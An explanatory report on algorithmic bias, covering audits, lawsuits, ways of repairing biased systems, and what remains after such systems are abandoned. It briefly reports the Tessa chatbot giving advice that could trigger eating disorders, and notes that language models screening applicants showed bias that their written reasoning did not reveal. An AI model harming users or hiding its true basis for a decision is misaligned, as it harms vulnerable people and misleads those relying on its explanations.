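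Researchers can also examine platforms without relying on the companies' auditors. Under Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act, researchers approved by a national regulator can request internal data to study risks to society. Access to public data has simpler conditions. In principle this avoids a major weakness of the audits, because researchers choose their own questions and the platform doesn't pay them. The detailed rules for internal data arrived only in 2025. *Making Meaningful Use of the EU's Digital Services Act* (Bruns, 2026), which contains notes on a conference talk by Katrin Weller, calls the access helpful but not a perfect solution. In December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million, partly because X had obstructed researchers' access to public data.

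### Lawsuits and agency duties in the United States

American discrimination law can apply to an old system whether or not anyone has audited it. Under the disparate impact doctrine, an employer can be liable for a practice that puts a protected group at a disadvantage without a good business reason, even if nobody intended to discriminate. The doctrine is especially useful against software because plaintiffs can seldom show that anyone meant a model to be biased.

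In April 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to give disparate-impact cases low priority. The order can't repeal the doctrine for employment, because Congress wrote it into statute in 1991, and rejected applicants can still sue. But it weakens Local Law 144, which relied partly on employers' fear of a federal investigation for its audits to improve hiring tools. If that fear fades, employers may publish bad results more readily but be less willing to act on them.

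The leading private case is Mobley v. Workday. Derek Mobley, who is Black, over 40 and disabled, sued the software company in 2023 (WSB-TV, *Workday faces lawsuit over AI bias in job application screenings*, 2026). He says Workday's software blocked him from more than 100 jobs before employers could consider him (Hale, *Workday accused of AI bias in job screening*, 2026). Workday denies discriminating.

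The case matters because it targets the vendor, Workday. In 2024 the court accepted that a software company could be liable as an agent of the employers that use its tools, and in 2025 it allowed other applicants aged 40 or over to join the age claim. In June 2026 the judge again refused to dismiss claims against Workday (Sellers, 2026, *Workday AI bias case moves forward, putting HR hiring tools on notice*). Workday had also argued that California's civil rights laws didn't apply, a position the judge called "odd" for a company based in California (Law360, *Workday Position In AI Bias Suit May Boomerang, Judge Says*). These rulings allow the case to continue but don't decide whether the software discriminated.

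A lawsuit can also force a company to reveal information that no audit law requires. In July 2025 the court told Workday to list the customers that had switched on AI features from HiredScore, a company Workday had bought. Outsiders could not have compiled that list from the audits employers choose to post. In discovery, each side must hand over evidence, which can include a model, its training data and its results for real applicants, so Mobley's experts could get white-box access that few New York auditors have. But courts often keep such material confidential, and the process is slow. More than three years after Mobley sued, there is still no public finding on whether the tools are biased.

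Federal agencies have a stricter duty for AI they use themselves. In April 2025 the White House budget office gave them a year to apply minimum safeguards, including testing, impact assessments and continued monitoring, to "high-impact" systems. It told them to stop using systems that didn't comply unless a senior official granted a waiver. The American rule has no general exemption for old systems, so it is tougher than the AI Act in this respect. But it binds only federal agencies, so it wouldn't have covered the home-care algorithm in Arkansas, which a state department ran.

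Colorado tried to cover private companies as well. The original version of its AI law, passed in 2024, required organisations to review their high-risk systems for discrimination every year, including systems already in use. In 2025, before anyone had to comply, the legislature postponed the start from February to 30 June 2026 while debate over the law's contents continued. *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions* (Cunningham and Witt, 2026) describes a growing number of state and local rules on hiring software elsewhere. An employer with staff in several states may have to comply with several sets of rules.

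### Are audit mandates worth having?

The best argument for audit mandates is that organisations rarely publish unfavourable results voluntarily. Local Law 144 made at least 116 audits public, and even their faults are useful to know about. Without the law, researchers couldn't have shown that some auditors test hiring tools on random numbers.

The usual objection to requiring audits is cost. European lawmakers postponed the AI Act's main duties because they found that compliance was a heavier burden than they had expected. But they blamed this largely on late standards and missing authorities, so part of the cost came from companies not knowing what the law would require. Verma and colleagues likewise complain that auditors have no standard tools or metrics.

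Putting some of the duty on vendors would also cost less. Suppose 500 employers use the same hiring tool and a full audit costs $20,000. Separate audits would cost $10 million. If the vendor paid for one full audit and each employer spent $2,000 checking its own threshold and results, the total would be about $1 million. New York's system of pooled data saves money in a similar way but doesn't require employers to check their own results, the only step that shows what happens to a particular employer's applicants. Small employers would still have too few applicants for a precise check, and a city may lack the power to regulate vendors based elsewhere.

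Critics are right that the current metrics are too narrow. Local Law 144 covers sex, race and ethnicity but not age or disability, so even a perfect audit would leave two of Mobley's three complaints untested. Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025), in *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*, also list the law's metrics, its coverage of different groups and the reliability of its data among the areas that need attention. They work for Eticas, which has built software to automate these audits, so they have no obvious reason to criticize the law. Gerchick and colleagues found that nearly every audit reported only the categories the law required. If auditors do only the legal minimum, they would probably report more categories if the law required them.

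The most serious objection is that an audit can make a biased system look respectable. Gerchick and colleagues found one audit that used only test data and marked every result green. One vendor announced that its audit had ensured its screening was free of "any biases", but the public version omitted the number of applicants in each group. One auditor awarded passes even when data on race or sex was missing for most applicants, and the researchers found no published audit in which it failed a tool. An employer or applicant who trusts such a verdict may be worse off than one who knows nobody has properly tested the tool.

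There is little evidence on whether mandated audits lead to better tools. Gerchick and colleagues found a matching 2024 report for only 13 of the 25 reports from 2023. Even with both reports, they often couldn't tell whether a change in the results came from the tool or the data, because the reports didn't identify the tool's version. An audit did change a system in Missouri, but the state received the figures while it was still deciding on its rule. Under Local Law 144, the tool is usually already in use, and a bad result has no automatic consequence.

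A law could require an employer to explain or correct any ratio below 0.8. This would give employers a stronger reason to act, but also to pick favourable data or claim that the law doesn't cover them, so it would work only if the regulator checked the data and those claims. A public register would be easier to introduce. Gerchick and colleagues recommend one that keeps every past audit, with version numbers and the dates of the data. Researchers could then check whether a tool's results improved from one version to the next, which nobody can reliably do with the audits New York employers publish now.

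## How can bias in a system be corrected while it stays in use?

A register of past audits could show whether a hiring tool had become less biased, but somebody would still have to change the tool. *Biased Algorithms Are Easier to Fix Than Biased People* (Mullainathan, 2019) takes the optimistic view that software is easier to change than people, and compares two studies that Mullainathan helped to write. In one, he and a colleague answered job advertisements with invented résumés, and those with typically white names received 50% more invitations to interview than those with typically Black names. The work took months and didn't reveal which employers were discriminating. Training people to resist unconscious bias seems to have only a modest effect. The other study examined biased software that hospitals used. The researchers could examine its decisions about hundreds of thousands of patients,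 and they soon had a prototype that would fix the bias.

Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2019), in *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms*, make a similar argument about proving discrimination in court. A manager may lie about the reasons for rejecting an applicant, or may not know them. With software, an investigator can change one detail of the application and run the software again. They can also look up which outcome the builders chose to predict and which data they used, without understanding the code. But this works only if companies keep the model and its training data and let others examine them. Without rules requiring this, Kleinberg and colleagues warn, discrimination could become even harder to detect. Mullainathan wrote that the United States didn't have the necessary regulation.

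The argument assumes that people can measure the bias and change the rule, and that the change reaches every decision. The hospital study is close to the most favourable case for the argument, so any problems there are likely to be worse elsewhere.

### Cost as a stand-in for need

American health systems run programmes that give patients with complex illnesses extra help, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments. Places are limited, so many systems choose patients using scores from commercial software. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined one widely used product using the records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients at a large teaching hospital. The hospital automatically put forward patients in the top 3% of scores and asked doctors to consider the rest of the top 45%.

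Black patients had to be sicker than white patients to get the same score. At the threshold for automatic selection, they had an average of 4.8 chronic illnesses, compared with 3.8 for white patients. The algorithm predicted each patient's medical costs for the next year, as a stand-in for how much care the patient would need, and did not use race. But among people with the same number of illnesses, Black patients' care cost $1,801 less a year. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest that poverty makes it harder to get care even with insurance, and that discrimination and mistrust also contribute to the gap.

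A routine audit would probably have passed this algorithm, because its cost predictions were well calibrated for both groups. At the median score, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 and white patients $4,995. The first premise holds only if somebody states what the score is for and checks it against that purpose. In *Algorithmic Bias Playbook*, a guide for health organisations, Obermeyer, Nissan and colleagues (2021) warn that no basic check will reveal a badly chosen label. The researchers who studied this algorithm also had its inputs, outputs and label, along with the patients' later health records, which outside auditors rarely get together.

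To estimate how much the bias mattered, Obermeyer and colleagues simulated a fairer selection. They replaced healthier white patients just above the threshold with sicker Black patients just below it, until the Black and white patients at the threshold were equally ill. The share of Black patients in the top 3% rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. This figure is a benchmark rather than the result of a repair, because the simulation used patients' actual illnesses in the year being predicted, which a real algorithm would not have as data.

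A real repair had a smaller effect. The researchers trained three new models that differed only in their label, and looked at the 3% of patients each model scored highest.

| Label | Share of all costs | Share of avoidable costs | Share of active chronic illnesses | Black patients selected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable costs (emergencies and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
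| Active chronic illnesses | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Predicting illness instead of total cost nearly doubled the share of Black patients among those selected. Patients selected by predicted illness accounted for less of the total spending than those selected by predicted cost, but for almost as much of the avoidable spending, which these programmes mainly try to prevent. A health system whose only goal was to save money would therefore have lost little by switching.

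### From a prototype to patients

The manufacturer confirmed the bias on its own data from 3.7 million patients, finding that Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic illnesses than white patients with the same scores. It then worked with the researchers on a label that combined health and cost, which cut the excess by 84%, to 7,758. Some of this reduction was to be expected, because the new label includes the kind of measure they used to judge it. The *Algorithmic Bias Playbook* also points out that patients have to see a doctor before anyone can diagnose them. If Black patients have more undiagnosed illness, the remaining bias is larger than measured.

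It is less clear how many patients benefited. The manufacturer hoped to include the improvements in a later version. *Unabashed Bias* (2021) reports that New York's financial and health regulators wrote to the manufacturer on the day the study came out. The researchers offered health systems free help with building a fairer algorithm, and Mullainathan reports that many accepted. Yet Obermeyer (2024), in *AI will transform medicine and the health care system*, told a US Senate committee that many of the biased algorithms the researchers had studied were still in use. He didn't say which ones, so the original product may or may not be among them.

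The second premise is therefore true in that somebody can change the rule, but that doesn't mean anybody will. One obstacle is that buyers may not know there is anything to change. Obermeyer complained that many developers still sell predictions of cost as predictions of "health risks" or "health needs". In the *Playbook*'s main example, the team using such a tool believes it predicts risk, but an auditor discovers from the developer's promotional material that it predicts spending.

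Narayanan (2025), in *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?*, finds it surprisingly hard to name many discriminatory algorithms that anyone has adequately fixed. The few examples include changes to Facebook's ad delivery system and to a risk tool used by British police. Another is Amazon's résumé screener, which the company scrapped because of gender bias instead of fixing it.

The third premise is weaker still, because people often make the final decision after seeing the score. At the hospital, 19.2% of the patients who joined the programme were Black. If doctors had picked patients at random from those with the same score, the figure would have been 18.3%. If they had picked the patients with the worst predicted health at each score, it would have been 26.9%. The doctors' discretion therefore corrected little of the bias, and it could also have weakened a correction to the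 score. Narayanan reports that after Kentucky's bail reform, judges in mostly white rural counties became more lenient than judges in racially mixed urban areas. White defendants therefore benefited more, although all the judges had received the same risk scores.

### Changing the threshold

An organisation that decides to repair a system has several options, which suit different faults.

| Repair | What it needs | Where it fails |
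|---|---|---|
| Change thresholds | Scores and people's group membership | The score is much less accurate for one group |
| Change the label | A better outcome in the records | Every available label has a similar bias |
| Retrain on new data | Recent records that the old system hasn't distorted | The label is wrong |
| Edit the model's internals | The model's weights | The bias comes from a trait nobody looked for |

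Changing thresholds is the quickest correction because the deployer can do it without the provider. It can equalise error rates between groups, but sometimes only by making decisions worse. Suppose the fraud score at the imaginary benefits office flags 80% of cheats and 20% of honest claimants in the north, but 70% of cheats and 30% of honest claimants in the south. If the office replaces a random third of its northern decisions with coin tosses, the northern rates also become 70% and 30%. This equalises the error rates, but the office now inspects more honest northerners and no southerner is better off.

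If cheating is more common in one district, a flag is more likely to be correct there, even when error rates are equal. Penn and Patty (2026), in *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior*, propose a second step for cases in which people respond to penalties. The office could adjust the fine in each district until cheating was equally common in both, which would make flags equally reliable. But people would then pay different fines for the same offence depending on where they live. Penn and Patty don't recommend this but want to make the trade-off explicit, and they note that governments already accept something similar when they scale fines to income. The method can't help when people don't choose the outcome, such as whether they are ill.

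Changing thresholds can even harm the group that an organisation wants to help. In *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning*, Liu, Dean and colleagues (2018) modelled how borrowers' credit scores change after they get a loan. In their model, repaying raises a borrower's score, but defaulting lowers it by more.

Suppose repaying a loan adds 75 points to a borrower's score and defaulting subtracts 150. A loan then raises a borrower's expected score only if their chance of repaying is above two-thirds. Suppose also that a default costs the lender four times what it earns from a repaid loan, so the lender prefers to lend only when the chance of repayment is above 80%. The majority group has 9,000 applicants, half with a 90% chance of repaying and half with a 50% chance. The minority group has 1,000 applicants, 200 with a 90% chance and 800 with a 50% chance.

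With no rule on approval rates, the lender approves half of the majority and a fifth of the minority, and the minority's average credit score rises by 10.5 points. If a regulator requires equal approval rates, the lender could refuse 2,700 good applicants from the majority, but it loses less money by approving another 300 from the minority, half of whom will default. The minority's average score then falls by 0.75 points.

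The result depends on how likely the people just below the old threshold are to repay. If those 300 applicants had a 75% chance of repaying, the same rule would have raised the minority's average score by about 16 points. Liu and colleagues also found that such rules help in a wider range of cases when the scores contain errors. But because of selective labels, a lender may have to lend to some of the people it used to refuse before it can know whether the rule will help or harm them.

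### Changing the label or the inputs

When a system is biased because its label measured the wrong thing, a new label can correct the cause, but someone has to construct it. The *Playbook* describes a medical centre that worried about its emergency triage. Nearly every American emergency department uses an index based partly on how many resources a patient is likely to need, which can vary with race and insurance. Doctors and nurses listed the conditions they wouldn't want to miss, and analysts translated the list into diagnoses and test results they could find in the records. Judged against this list, the existing index identified critical conditions much better in white patients than in Black patients. The list can also serve as a label for a replacement index.

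An organisation can test possible labels before rebuilding a system. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases in Health Care* (2025) reanalysed the data on health costs using a method called AEquity. The method needed data from only 1,024 patients, 3% of those available, to identify the least biased of the three labels. However, such a method can choose only among recorded outcomes.

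If no better label exists, changing the inputs may help. Removing race could not have fixed the hospital algorithm, because race was never an input. Kleinberg and colleagues show that adding race can sometimes reduce bias. Suppose teachers write weaker references for Black students than for white students of the same ability. A model that predicts college grades can learn to correct for this only if race is one of its inputs, which discrimination law may not allow.

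Some inputs do harm when the label is biased. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* (2024) argues against the common advice to give a model as much information as possible. Because arrests depend partly on where police patrol, leaving out a person's neighbourhood makes a model worse at predicting arrests but can make it better at predicting crime. A good repair can therefore lower the model's accuracy on the biased label, and a developer who looks only at that accuracy may undo the repair.

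### Retraining, and Epic's sepsis model

Retraining suits a model that worked well at first but has gone out of date. *Sustainable deployment of clinical prediction tools* (Davis, Embí and Matheny, 2024) describes how patients, treatments and record-keeping all change after a hospital adopts a model. A technical team can prepare for predictable changes, such as a new coding standard for diagnoses. Other changes appear only as a slow loss of accuracy, which monitoring software can detect and use to trigger retraining. Hospitals have mostly waited for staff to complain instead, by which time patients may already have been at risk and staff may have lost trust in the tool.

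Even good monitoring doesn't guarantee that a model can be fixed. Davis and colleagues note that a model sometimes can't be adapted until enough data has accumulated under the new conditions, and that an update may not restore acceptable performance. The new model is also trained on records that contain any gaps the old score left.

Retraining on new data doesn't correct a wrong label either. When Obermeyer and colleagues trained a new cost model on the hospital's own patients, 14.1% of the patients it selected were Black, compared with 17.7% for the original model. They tested the new model on only a third of the data, so the two figures aren't strictly comparable, but retraining clearly hadn't solved the problem.

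The best-known overhaul of a medical model combined several repairs. Epic, which makes electronic record systems for American hospitals, sold the model to warn of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested it on 38,455 admissions at the University of Michigan. Out of every 1,000 admissions, about 66 involved sepsis. The model raised an alert in about 180 admissions but caught only 22 of the 66 sepsis cases. Its AUC was 0.63, while Epic had reported at least 0.76. These results show poor overall performance, not a gap between groups.

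The health news site STAT reported in 2022 that Epic had changed the model. The new version used a more widely accepted definition of when sepsis begins, which amounts to a new label. It also relied less on whether doctors had ordered antibiotics. Antibiotic orders had made the old model look better than it was, because a doctor who orders them often suspects an infection already and doesn't need the warning. Epic also advised hospitals to train the model on their own patients before using it.

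Local training should make the model fit each hospital better, but a single correction then no longer reaches every hospital. Each hospital has to test its own version, and a small hospital may not have enough sepsis cases to do this well. A hospital with 2,000 admissions a year would have only about 130 cases a year at Michigan's rate of sepsis.

### Editing a language model

An employer that screens applicants with a language model usually can't change its label or retrain it. The easiest remedy is to add an instruction not to discriminate. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, found that such instructions worked in simple tests but failed in more realistic ones. They gave models including GPT-4o and Claude 4 Sonnet details a real employer might supply, such as the company's name, a description of its culture and an instruction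 to accept only the top 10% of candidates. Interview rates then differed between groups by up to 12%, even with instructions against bias.

When a bias appeared, it favoured Black over white candidates and women over men. The earlier résumé audit by An, Huang and colleagues found that models scored Black men lower than white men. The direction of the bias may therefore depend on the model and the instructions, so an employer that corrected for a published result without testing its own setup could make the bias worse.

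Hiding applicants' names isn't enough either, because the models could infer race from details such as the college a person attended. A recruiter who read the models' written reasoning would have found no sign of the bias.

Karvonen and Marks had more success editing the models' internals. A language model turns the text it reads into long lists of numbers. The researchers compared these lists for texts with different racial or gender cues to find the direction in which the cues shift the numbers. While the model reads an application, the edit sets the value along that direction to a neutral one. For example, if typically Black names produce a value of 3 and typically white names a value of 1, the edit sets both to 2 and changes nothing else. This usually reduced the gap in interview rates to less than 1%, and always to less than 2.5%, with little loss of general ability.

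The edit requires access to the model's weights, so the researchers could apply it only to openly available models. An employer that rents a closed model would have to ask the provider to make the edit. The edit also removes only the traits somebody has looked for, so age and disability would need their own directions, and the search would have to be repeated for a new version of the model. The models in the study are now out of date, but the method could be used on newer ones.

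A hiring tool that selects people from different groups for interviews at equal rates may still be bad at choosing employees. Narayanan complains that vendors of hiring software advertise their bias audits but have never let independent auditors test whether the software predicts job performance. Retorio, a tool that assessed applicants from videos, gave much higher scores to the same video when journalists digitally added a bookshelf. Correcting such a tool for race and gender would not stop its scores from depending on irrelevant details like the bookshelf. Johnson and colleagues point out that critics of some systems object to the systems existing at all, and in those cases the question is whether to switch the system off.

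### Giving back lost time

All these repairs apply only to future decisions, so they don't help a patient whom the hospital algorithm passed over last year. Past decisions were corrected in one rare case, which involved the formula that American laboratories used to estimate kidney function from a blood test. The formula isn't AI, but the case shows what correcting past decisions requires.

A common version of the formula multiplied the result by 1.159 if the patient was Black. *Awareness of Racial and Ethnic Bias and Potential Solutions to Address Bias* (2023) explains that this implied Black people had healthier kidneys than otherwise similar white people, and that it could restrict their access to transplants. Patients can start accumulating waiting time for a kidney once their estimated function falls to 20. With the multiplier, a Black patient's unadjusted result had to fall to about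 17.3. If their kidney function was declining by 1.5 points a year, they would have started accumulating waiting time almost two years later than a white patient with the same blood test results.

In 2021 a task force of two American kidney organisations recommended a new formula that estimates kidney function without using race. Inker, Eneanya and colleagues (2021) compared the old and new formulas with direct measurements in *New Creatinine- and Cystatin C–Based Equations to Estimate GFR without Race*. The old formula overestimated kidney function by a median of 3.7 points in Black people and 0.5 in others. The new one underestimated it by 3.6 points in Black people and overestimated it by 3.9 in others, so the gap between the groups' errors grew and changed direction. A low estimate helps patients who need a transplant by letting them join the queue sooner, but it can hurt patients in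 other decisions, for example if a doctor withholds a drug because their kidneys seem too weak. Adding a second blood marker, cystatin C, made the estimates more accurate and reduced the difference between groups.

The national transplant network banned the race-based calculation in 2022. From January 2023, it also required hospitals to identify Black patients on their waiting lists who would have qualified earlier without the calculation, and to have their waiting times corrected. The Associated Press reported that by mid-March 2024, more than 14,300 people had gained an average of two years of credit toward their waiting time, and more than 2,800 of them had received a transplant. Some of them would have received a kidney without the correction.

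Kidneys are scarce, so patients who moved up the list moved ahead of others who had done nothing wrong. The correction came too late for people who had died waiting, and it could not help those whose doctors had never referred them for a transplant. For the rest, hospitals could calculate the missing waiting time only if they could still find the old blood tests.

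## What remains after a biased system is switched off?

American hospitals replaced the kidney formula and kept estimating kidney function. An organisation can instead stop using a system altogether, as critics tend to demand when they think no repair would be enough. This ends the system's outputs but doesn't by itself change decisions the organisation has already made. Researchers call the effects that outlast a system its algorithmic imprint.

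### How organisations come to give up a system

In the main study of how this happens, Johnson and colleagues examined 40 contested systems. They searched research papers and three databases of AI incidents, asked campaigners and academics for more examples, and ran extra searches for countries outside the United States and Europe. They picked systems that people had campaigned to stop, aiming for a range of uses and enough public documents to build a timeline for each. By the time they wrote, organisations had abandoned 24 of the 40.

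The timelines follow six phases, although some campaigns skip a phase or return to an earlier one. First, the public learns that a system exists or that it does harm (discovery). Critics then test it or request records about it (diagnosis), spread what they find (dissemination) and argue with the owner (dialogue). The owner, a court or a legislature decides whether to repair, keep or drop the system (decision). Finally, the owner stops using it and people seek redress (death).

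After the public learns of a system or its faults, the operator may take days or many months to announce its end. The US National Eating Disorders Association released a chatbot called Tessa in February 2022. In May 2023 an activist posted screenshots of Tessa giving advice that could trigger an eating disorder, and two days later the association announced that it would shut the chatbot down. In Pittsburgh, the police began using software that predicted crime hot spots, and the public learned of it 20 months later from a research paper. Another 20 months passed before the city said the pilot had ended.

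Johnson and colleagues found that consumer products were usually abandoned faster than systems that organisations use on people who may not know about them. Systems were also abandoned faster when few other processes depended on them, when the owner announced its plans early, when outsiders could test the system, and when the press covered the criticism. It helped if critics knew what the owner hoped to gain, because they could then dispute the goal itself. Legislatures could ban a type of system fairly quickly, but court cases took years.

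These are patterns in a small sample, and nobody has measured how much each factor matters. Tessa differed from the Pittsburgh software in nearly all these respects, so comparing the two can't show which difference was decisive. The researchers searched in English and relied on public documents, which seldom reveal private motives such as cost. They chose only systems that somebody had objected to, so the sample leaves out unnoticed harmful systems and systems their owners dropped quietly. The 24 out of 40 is therefore not a success rate for campaigns. The count is also generous, because a product sold to many customers counted as abandoned if one of them had dropped it.

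Chappidi and Singh (2026), in *To Build or Not to Build?*, give a better idea of the quiet cases. They reviewed 2,109 entries in an incident database and found 91 abandoned AI systems, 77 of which had already been in use. Ethical concerns contributed to 81 of the 91 decisions to abandon a system. The researchers also surveyed people who work on AI, who described 17 projects that their organisations had abandoned or, in their view, should have. Ethical concerns played a part in only three of these, while technical problems during development were a factor in 14 and a shortage of money, time or skills in nine.

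The survey had only 28 usable responses, so the exact numbers mean little, but the contrast is plausible because journalists write about scandals, while developers know about the projects that ran out of data. Owners may also prefer to give a practical reason for withdrawing a system. When Stanford withdrew its language model Alpaca, which critics said spread misinformation, a spokesperson publicly mentioned only the cost of maintaining it.

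### The A-level grades of 2020

The idea of an algorithmic imprint comes from a study of A-levels, the exams that decide which university many British students can attend. The pandemic forced the cancellation of the 2020 exams, so England's exam regulator, Ofqual, had to award grades without them. Schools proposed a grade for each student and ranked their students in each subject. Ofqual's algorithm used the rankings but mostly ignored the proposed grades. It took the grades that the school's earlier students had received in the subject, adjusted them for how well the new students had done in previous exams, and assigned them in rank order. Officials designed this procedure themselves rather than using machine learning.

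Suppose 20 students take chemistry at a school whose adjusted past results allow 10% As, 40% Bs and 50% Cs. The top two students get an A, the next eight a B and the last ten a C. If teachers had proposed As for six students, four of those six get a B instead, however well they might have done in the exam. An outstanding student at a school with no history of top grades had little chance of getting one.

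The algorithm lowered nearly 40% of the grades that teachers in England had proposed. In very small classes, which are more common at private schools, it left the teachers' grades alone because there was too little data to adjust them. As a result, according to Stinson (2022) in *Fuck the Algorithm*, grades tended to fall at state schools, while private school students were more likely to see theirs rise. Checking beforehand that the algorithm treated groups equally might not have solved the problem. *Beyond "Fairness"* (2021) objects to the algorithm's premise of assigning grades based on past performance, which reproduces existing inequality.

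Ofqual had explained its method in a 319-page report, and *Teaching Resources for Embedding Ethics in Mathematics* (2023) asks students how accessible that report was to the public. After days of protest, the government withdrew the algorithm. Students received the grades their teachers had proposed, or the algorithm's grade if it was higher, so the algorithm still determined some final grades.

Schools in more than 160 countries offer A-levels, and students outside Britain protested too. For *The Algorithmic Imprint*, Ehsan, Singh and colleagues (2022) worked with people in Bangladesh for more than a year and conducted 47 interviews. They concluded that removing the grading algorithm had not undone its effects on students, teachers and parents, which they traced at the infrastructural, social and individual levels.

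The replacement grades show that an imprint can be infrastructural, because schools had produced them as inputs for the algorithm. They became the final results without the check that Ofqual had planned. This could also change social relations, since students unhappy with their new grades could now blame their teachers. The evidence of effects on individuals is more direct. In Georgia Tech's *The Algorithm and the Damage Done*, Ehsan said that most of the students in the study had ended up with better grades but were still angry.

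The interviews are good evidence that people still felt wronged, but they can't show how much of this feeling came from the algorithm. The pandemic had also disrupted these students' education. Some had older complaints about A-levels, including one who resented paying a former colonial power for proof of being as clever as a British student. Withdrawing the algorithm couldn't resolve those older complaints, and it would be a mistake to count all of the students' anger as the algorithm's imprint.

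### Decisions that stand

Reissuing every student's grade was unusual. In most of the cases that Johnson and colleagues studied, the owner stopped using the system but left its past decisions in place. Compensation was even rarer, and the Dutch payments to parents were one of the few examples.

Oregon is a typical case. From 2018, its child welfare staff used a risk score to help decide which reports of abuse or neglect to investigate. The state's Department of Human Services had adapted the tool from the one in Allegheny County and added a statistical correction for bias. In April 2022 the Associated Press reported concerns about racial bias in the Allegheny tool, and within weeks Oregon announced that it would drop its own. The press coverage may have mattered less than the timing suggests, since a spokesperson said officials had long been considering a change, according to PBS's *Oregon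 dropping AI tool used to help decide child abuse cases*.

As far as Johnson and colleagues could tell, Oregon did not reopen any closed investigations. WHYY's *An algorithm that screens for child neglect raises concerns* reports that the state didn't share the scores, which left families in a poor position to ask for a review. What a review should do is also unclear. If a high score led to a needless investigation, a second one would make things worse for the family, although correcting its file might help. If a low score led staff to overlook a child in danger, somebody should look again, but that could mean investigating many families whom the state had rightly left alone.

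Money is easier to give back, but even that can take a lot of work, as it did in Idaho. In 2011 the state cut the care budgets of many adults with developmental disabilities, using the formula that their lawyers later found in hidden spreadsheet cells. One man who needed help with eating lost 27% of his assistance. A federal court halted the cuts in 2014 and let people return to the highest budget they had received since July 2011. The restored care was worth an estimated total of over $16 million (ACLU of Idaho, *Injunction will restore over $16 million in assistance to adults*, 2014).

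The claimants' lawyers spent more than $40,000 on experts and 2,000 hours of their own time to reach a settlement, according to Johnson and colleagues. In June 2016 the judge ordered that they be paid about $400,700 (U.S. District Court for the District of Idaho, *Order of Disbursment*, 2016). A later dispute over a missed deadline brought them another $115,380. That is a small sum compared with $16 million of care, but few people who lose benefits can find lawyers willing to pursue a case for more than a decade.

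Idaho was still using the tool in March 2025, nine years after the court found it so unreliable and arbitrary that it violated the claimants' right to due process. Under the settlement, the state would keep using the old tool while it developed a new one, and people could choose their earlier budget if it was higher. The parties hoped to have the new tool by 2019, and the court later set a deadline of June 2022 (U.S. District Court for the District of Idaho, *Memorandum Decision and Order*, 2025).

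Idaho chose a replacement tool, but the tool's publisher refused to let claimants see the manual. The ACLU of Idaho's *Medicaid holds online update on assessment tool* (2025) recounts that the court ruled it would be unconstitutional to base budgets on a secret manual. The publisher then stopped working with Idaho. In 2025 the judge held the department in contempt, mainly because it had delayed the new tool without asking the court, but said the decision was close and acknowledged the department's serious efforts. In January 2026 the department was back to "square one", according to the Idaho Legislature's *Residential Habilitation Budget Reduction Option Overview* (2026).

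Johnson and colleagues discuss Idaho's system as one that the law ended. A court victory can make a system appear to have ended while staff still use it. The settlement protects people who have an older, higher budget, but someone who joined the programme recently may have no such budget to return to.

Idaho never launched the replacement, but companies that support disabled adults had already reorganised their businesses around the services it was supposed to bring, so the state raised their payment rate to keep them solvent. In January 2026 officials presented ending that increase as a way to save money. Together with another cut, this would leave the companies' rates 10% lower than in September 2025.

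### Products under new names

When a customer cancels a contract, the vendor can keep selling the product to others. Los Angeles police began using PredPol's crime forecasts in 2011 and later dropped them amid public protest. Palo Alto also ended its contract, but public records showed that PredPol still had contracts with dozens of other American cities, many of them previously undisclosed.

After losing Los Angeles as a customer, PredPol renamed itself Geolitica and stopped calling itself "The Predictive Policing Company". In 2023 SoundThinking, which makes the gunshot detector ShotSpotter, acquired some of Geolitica's intellectual property. Johnson and colleagues wrote in 2024 that SoundThinking still maintained versions of the forecasting algorithm. A police department considering such a product today could easily miss the research on feedback loops in PredPol, because the product no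 longer has that name.

Pittsburgh protected itself better by banning predictive policing in general rather than one product. The city council passed the ban in September 2020, after the city's pilot had ended, and it still applies if a system is renamed or changes owner. But the ban doesn't protect other cities, and neither would a court ruling against one customer if the vendor could keep selling the system.

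Chappidi and Singh found that so many apparent abandonments were temporary or partial that they had to exclude them from their count. Uber suspended its self-driving cars in Tempe but kept running them in Pittsburgh. Malta stopped a video surveillance programme and years later appointed a new board to oversee it. HireVue removed facial analysis from its hiring software but kept the rest. Several survey respondents expected their organisations to resume an abandoned project once they had more time or staff.

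Bringing a system back can be reasonable if someone has fixed the fault, or if the fault lay in one customer's data or threshold. New customers can judge this only if they know why the previous customer stopped using the system. Johnson and colleagues found that relatively few owners had published their reasons.

### Deleting the data and the models

An owner that switches a system off may keep the model and its data. The US Federal Trade Commission has sometimes ordered companies to delete both. The drugstore chain Rite Aid used facial recognition in more than 200 stores to watch for people it suspected of crimes, and stopped in 2020 after a Reuters investigation. In 2023 the commission banned Rite Aid from using the technology for five years and ordered it to delete the images it had collected and any models or algorithms derived from them. The commission had issued a similar order in 2021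 against Everalbum, a photo storage company that had trained facial recognition on its customers' pictures.

These orders cover models because a company that deletes only the pictures could keep using the models it trained on them. But the commission acts against unfair or deceptive business practices, so a model isn't subject to deletion merely because its error rates differ between groups. The commission also can't order a state welfare department to delete a model.

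It is hard to verify that a company has deleted a banned model. The company has to confirm the deletion to the commission, which can take it to court if the statement is false, but outsiders can't see its servers. An inspector with a hash of the model could search for exact copies but would miss altered ones, and no search can rule out a copy on an undisclosed disk.

Models derived from the banned one are even harder to find. A company might have trained a second model on the first one's answers, and traits can pass between models unnoticed, as the animal preferences did. An inspector can realistically confirm that known files are gone and that the training records of the company's current models don't list the banned data. This evidence is useful, but its reliability depends on those records.

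Deleting a model doesn't remove its influence on other records. If the imaginary benefits office deleted its fraud score but kept the inspection files the score had skewed, a new provider that trained a model on those files could rebuild much of the old bias without seeing the old model.

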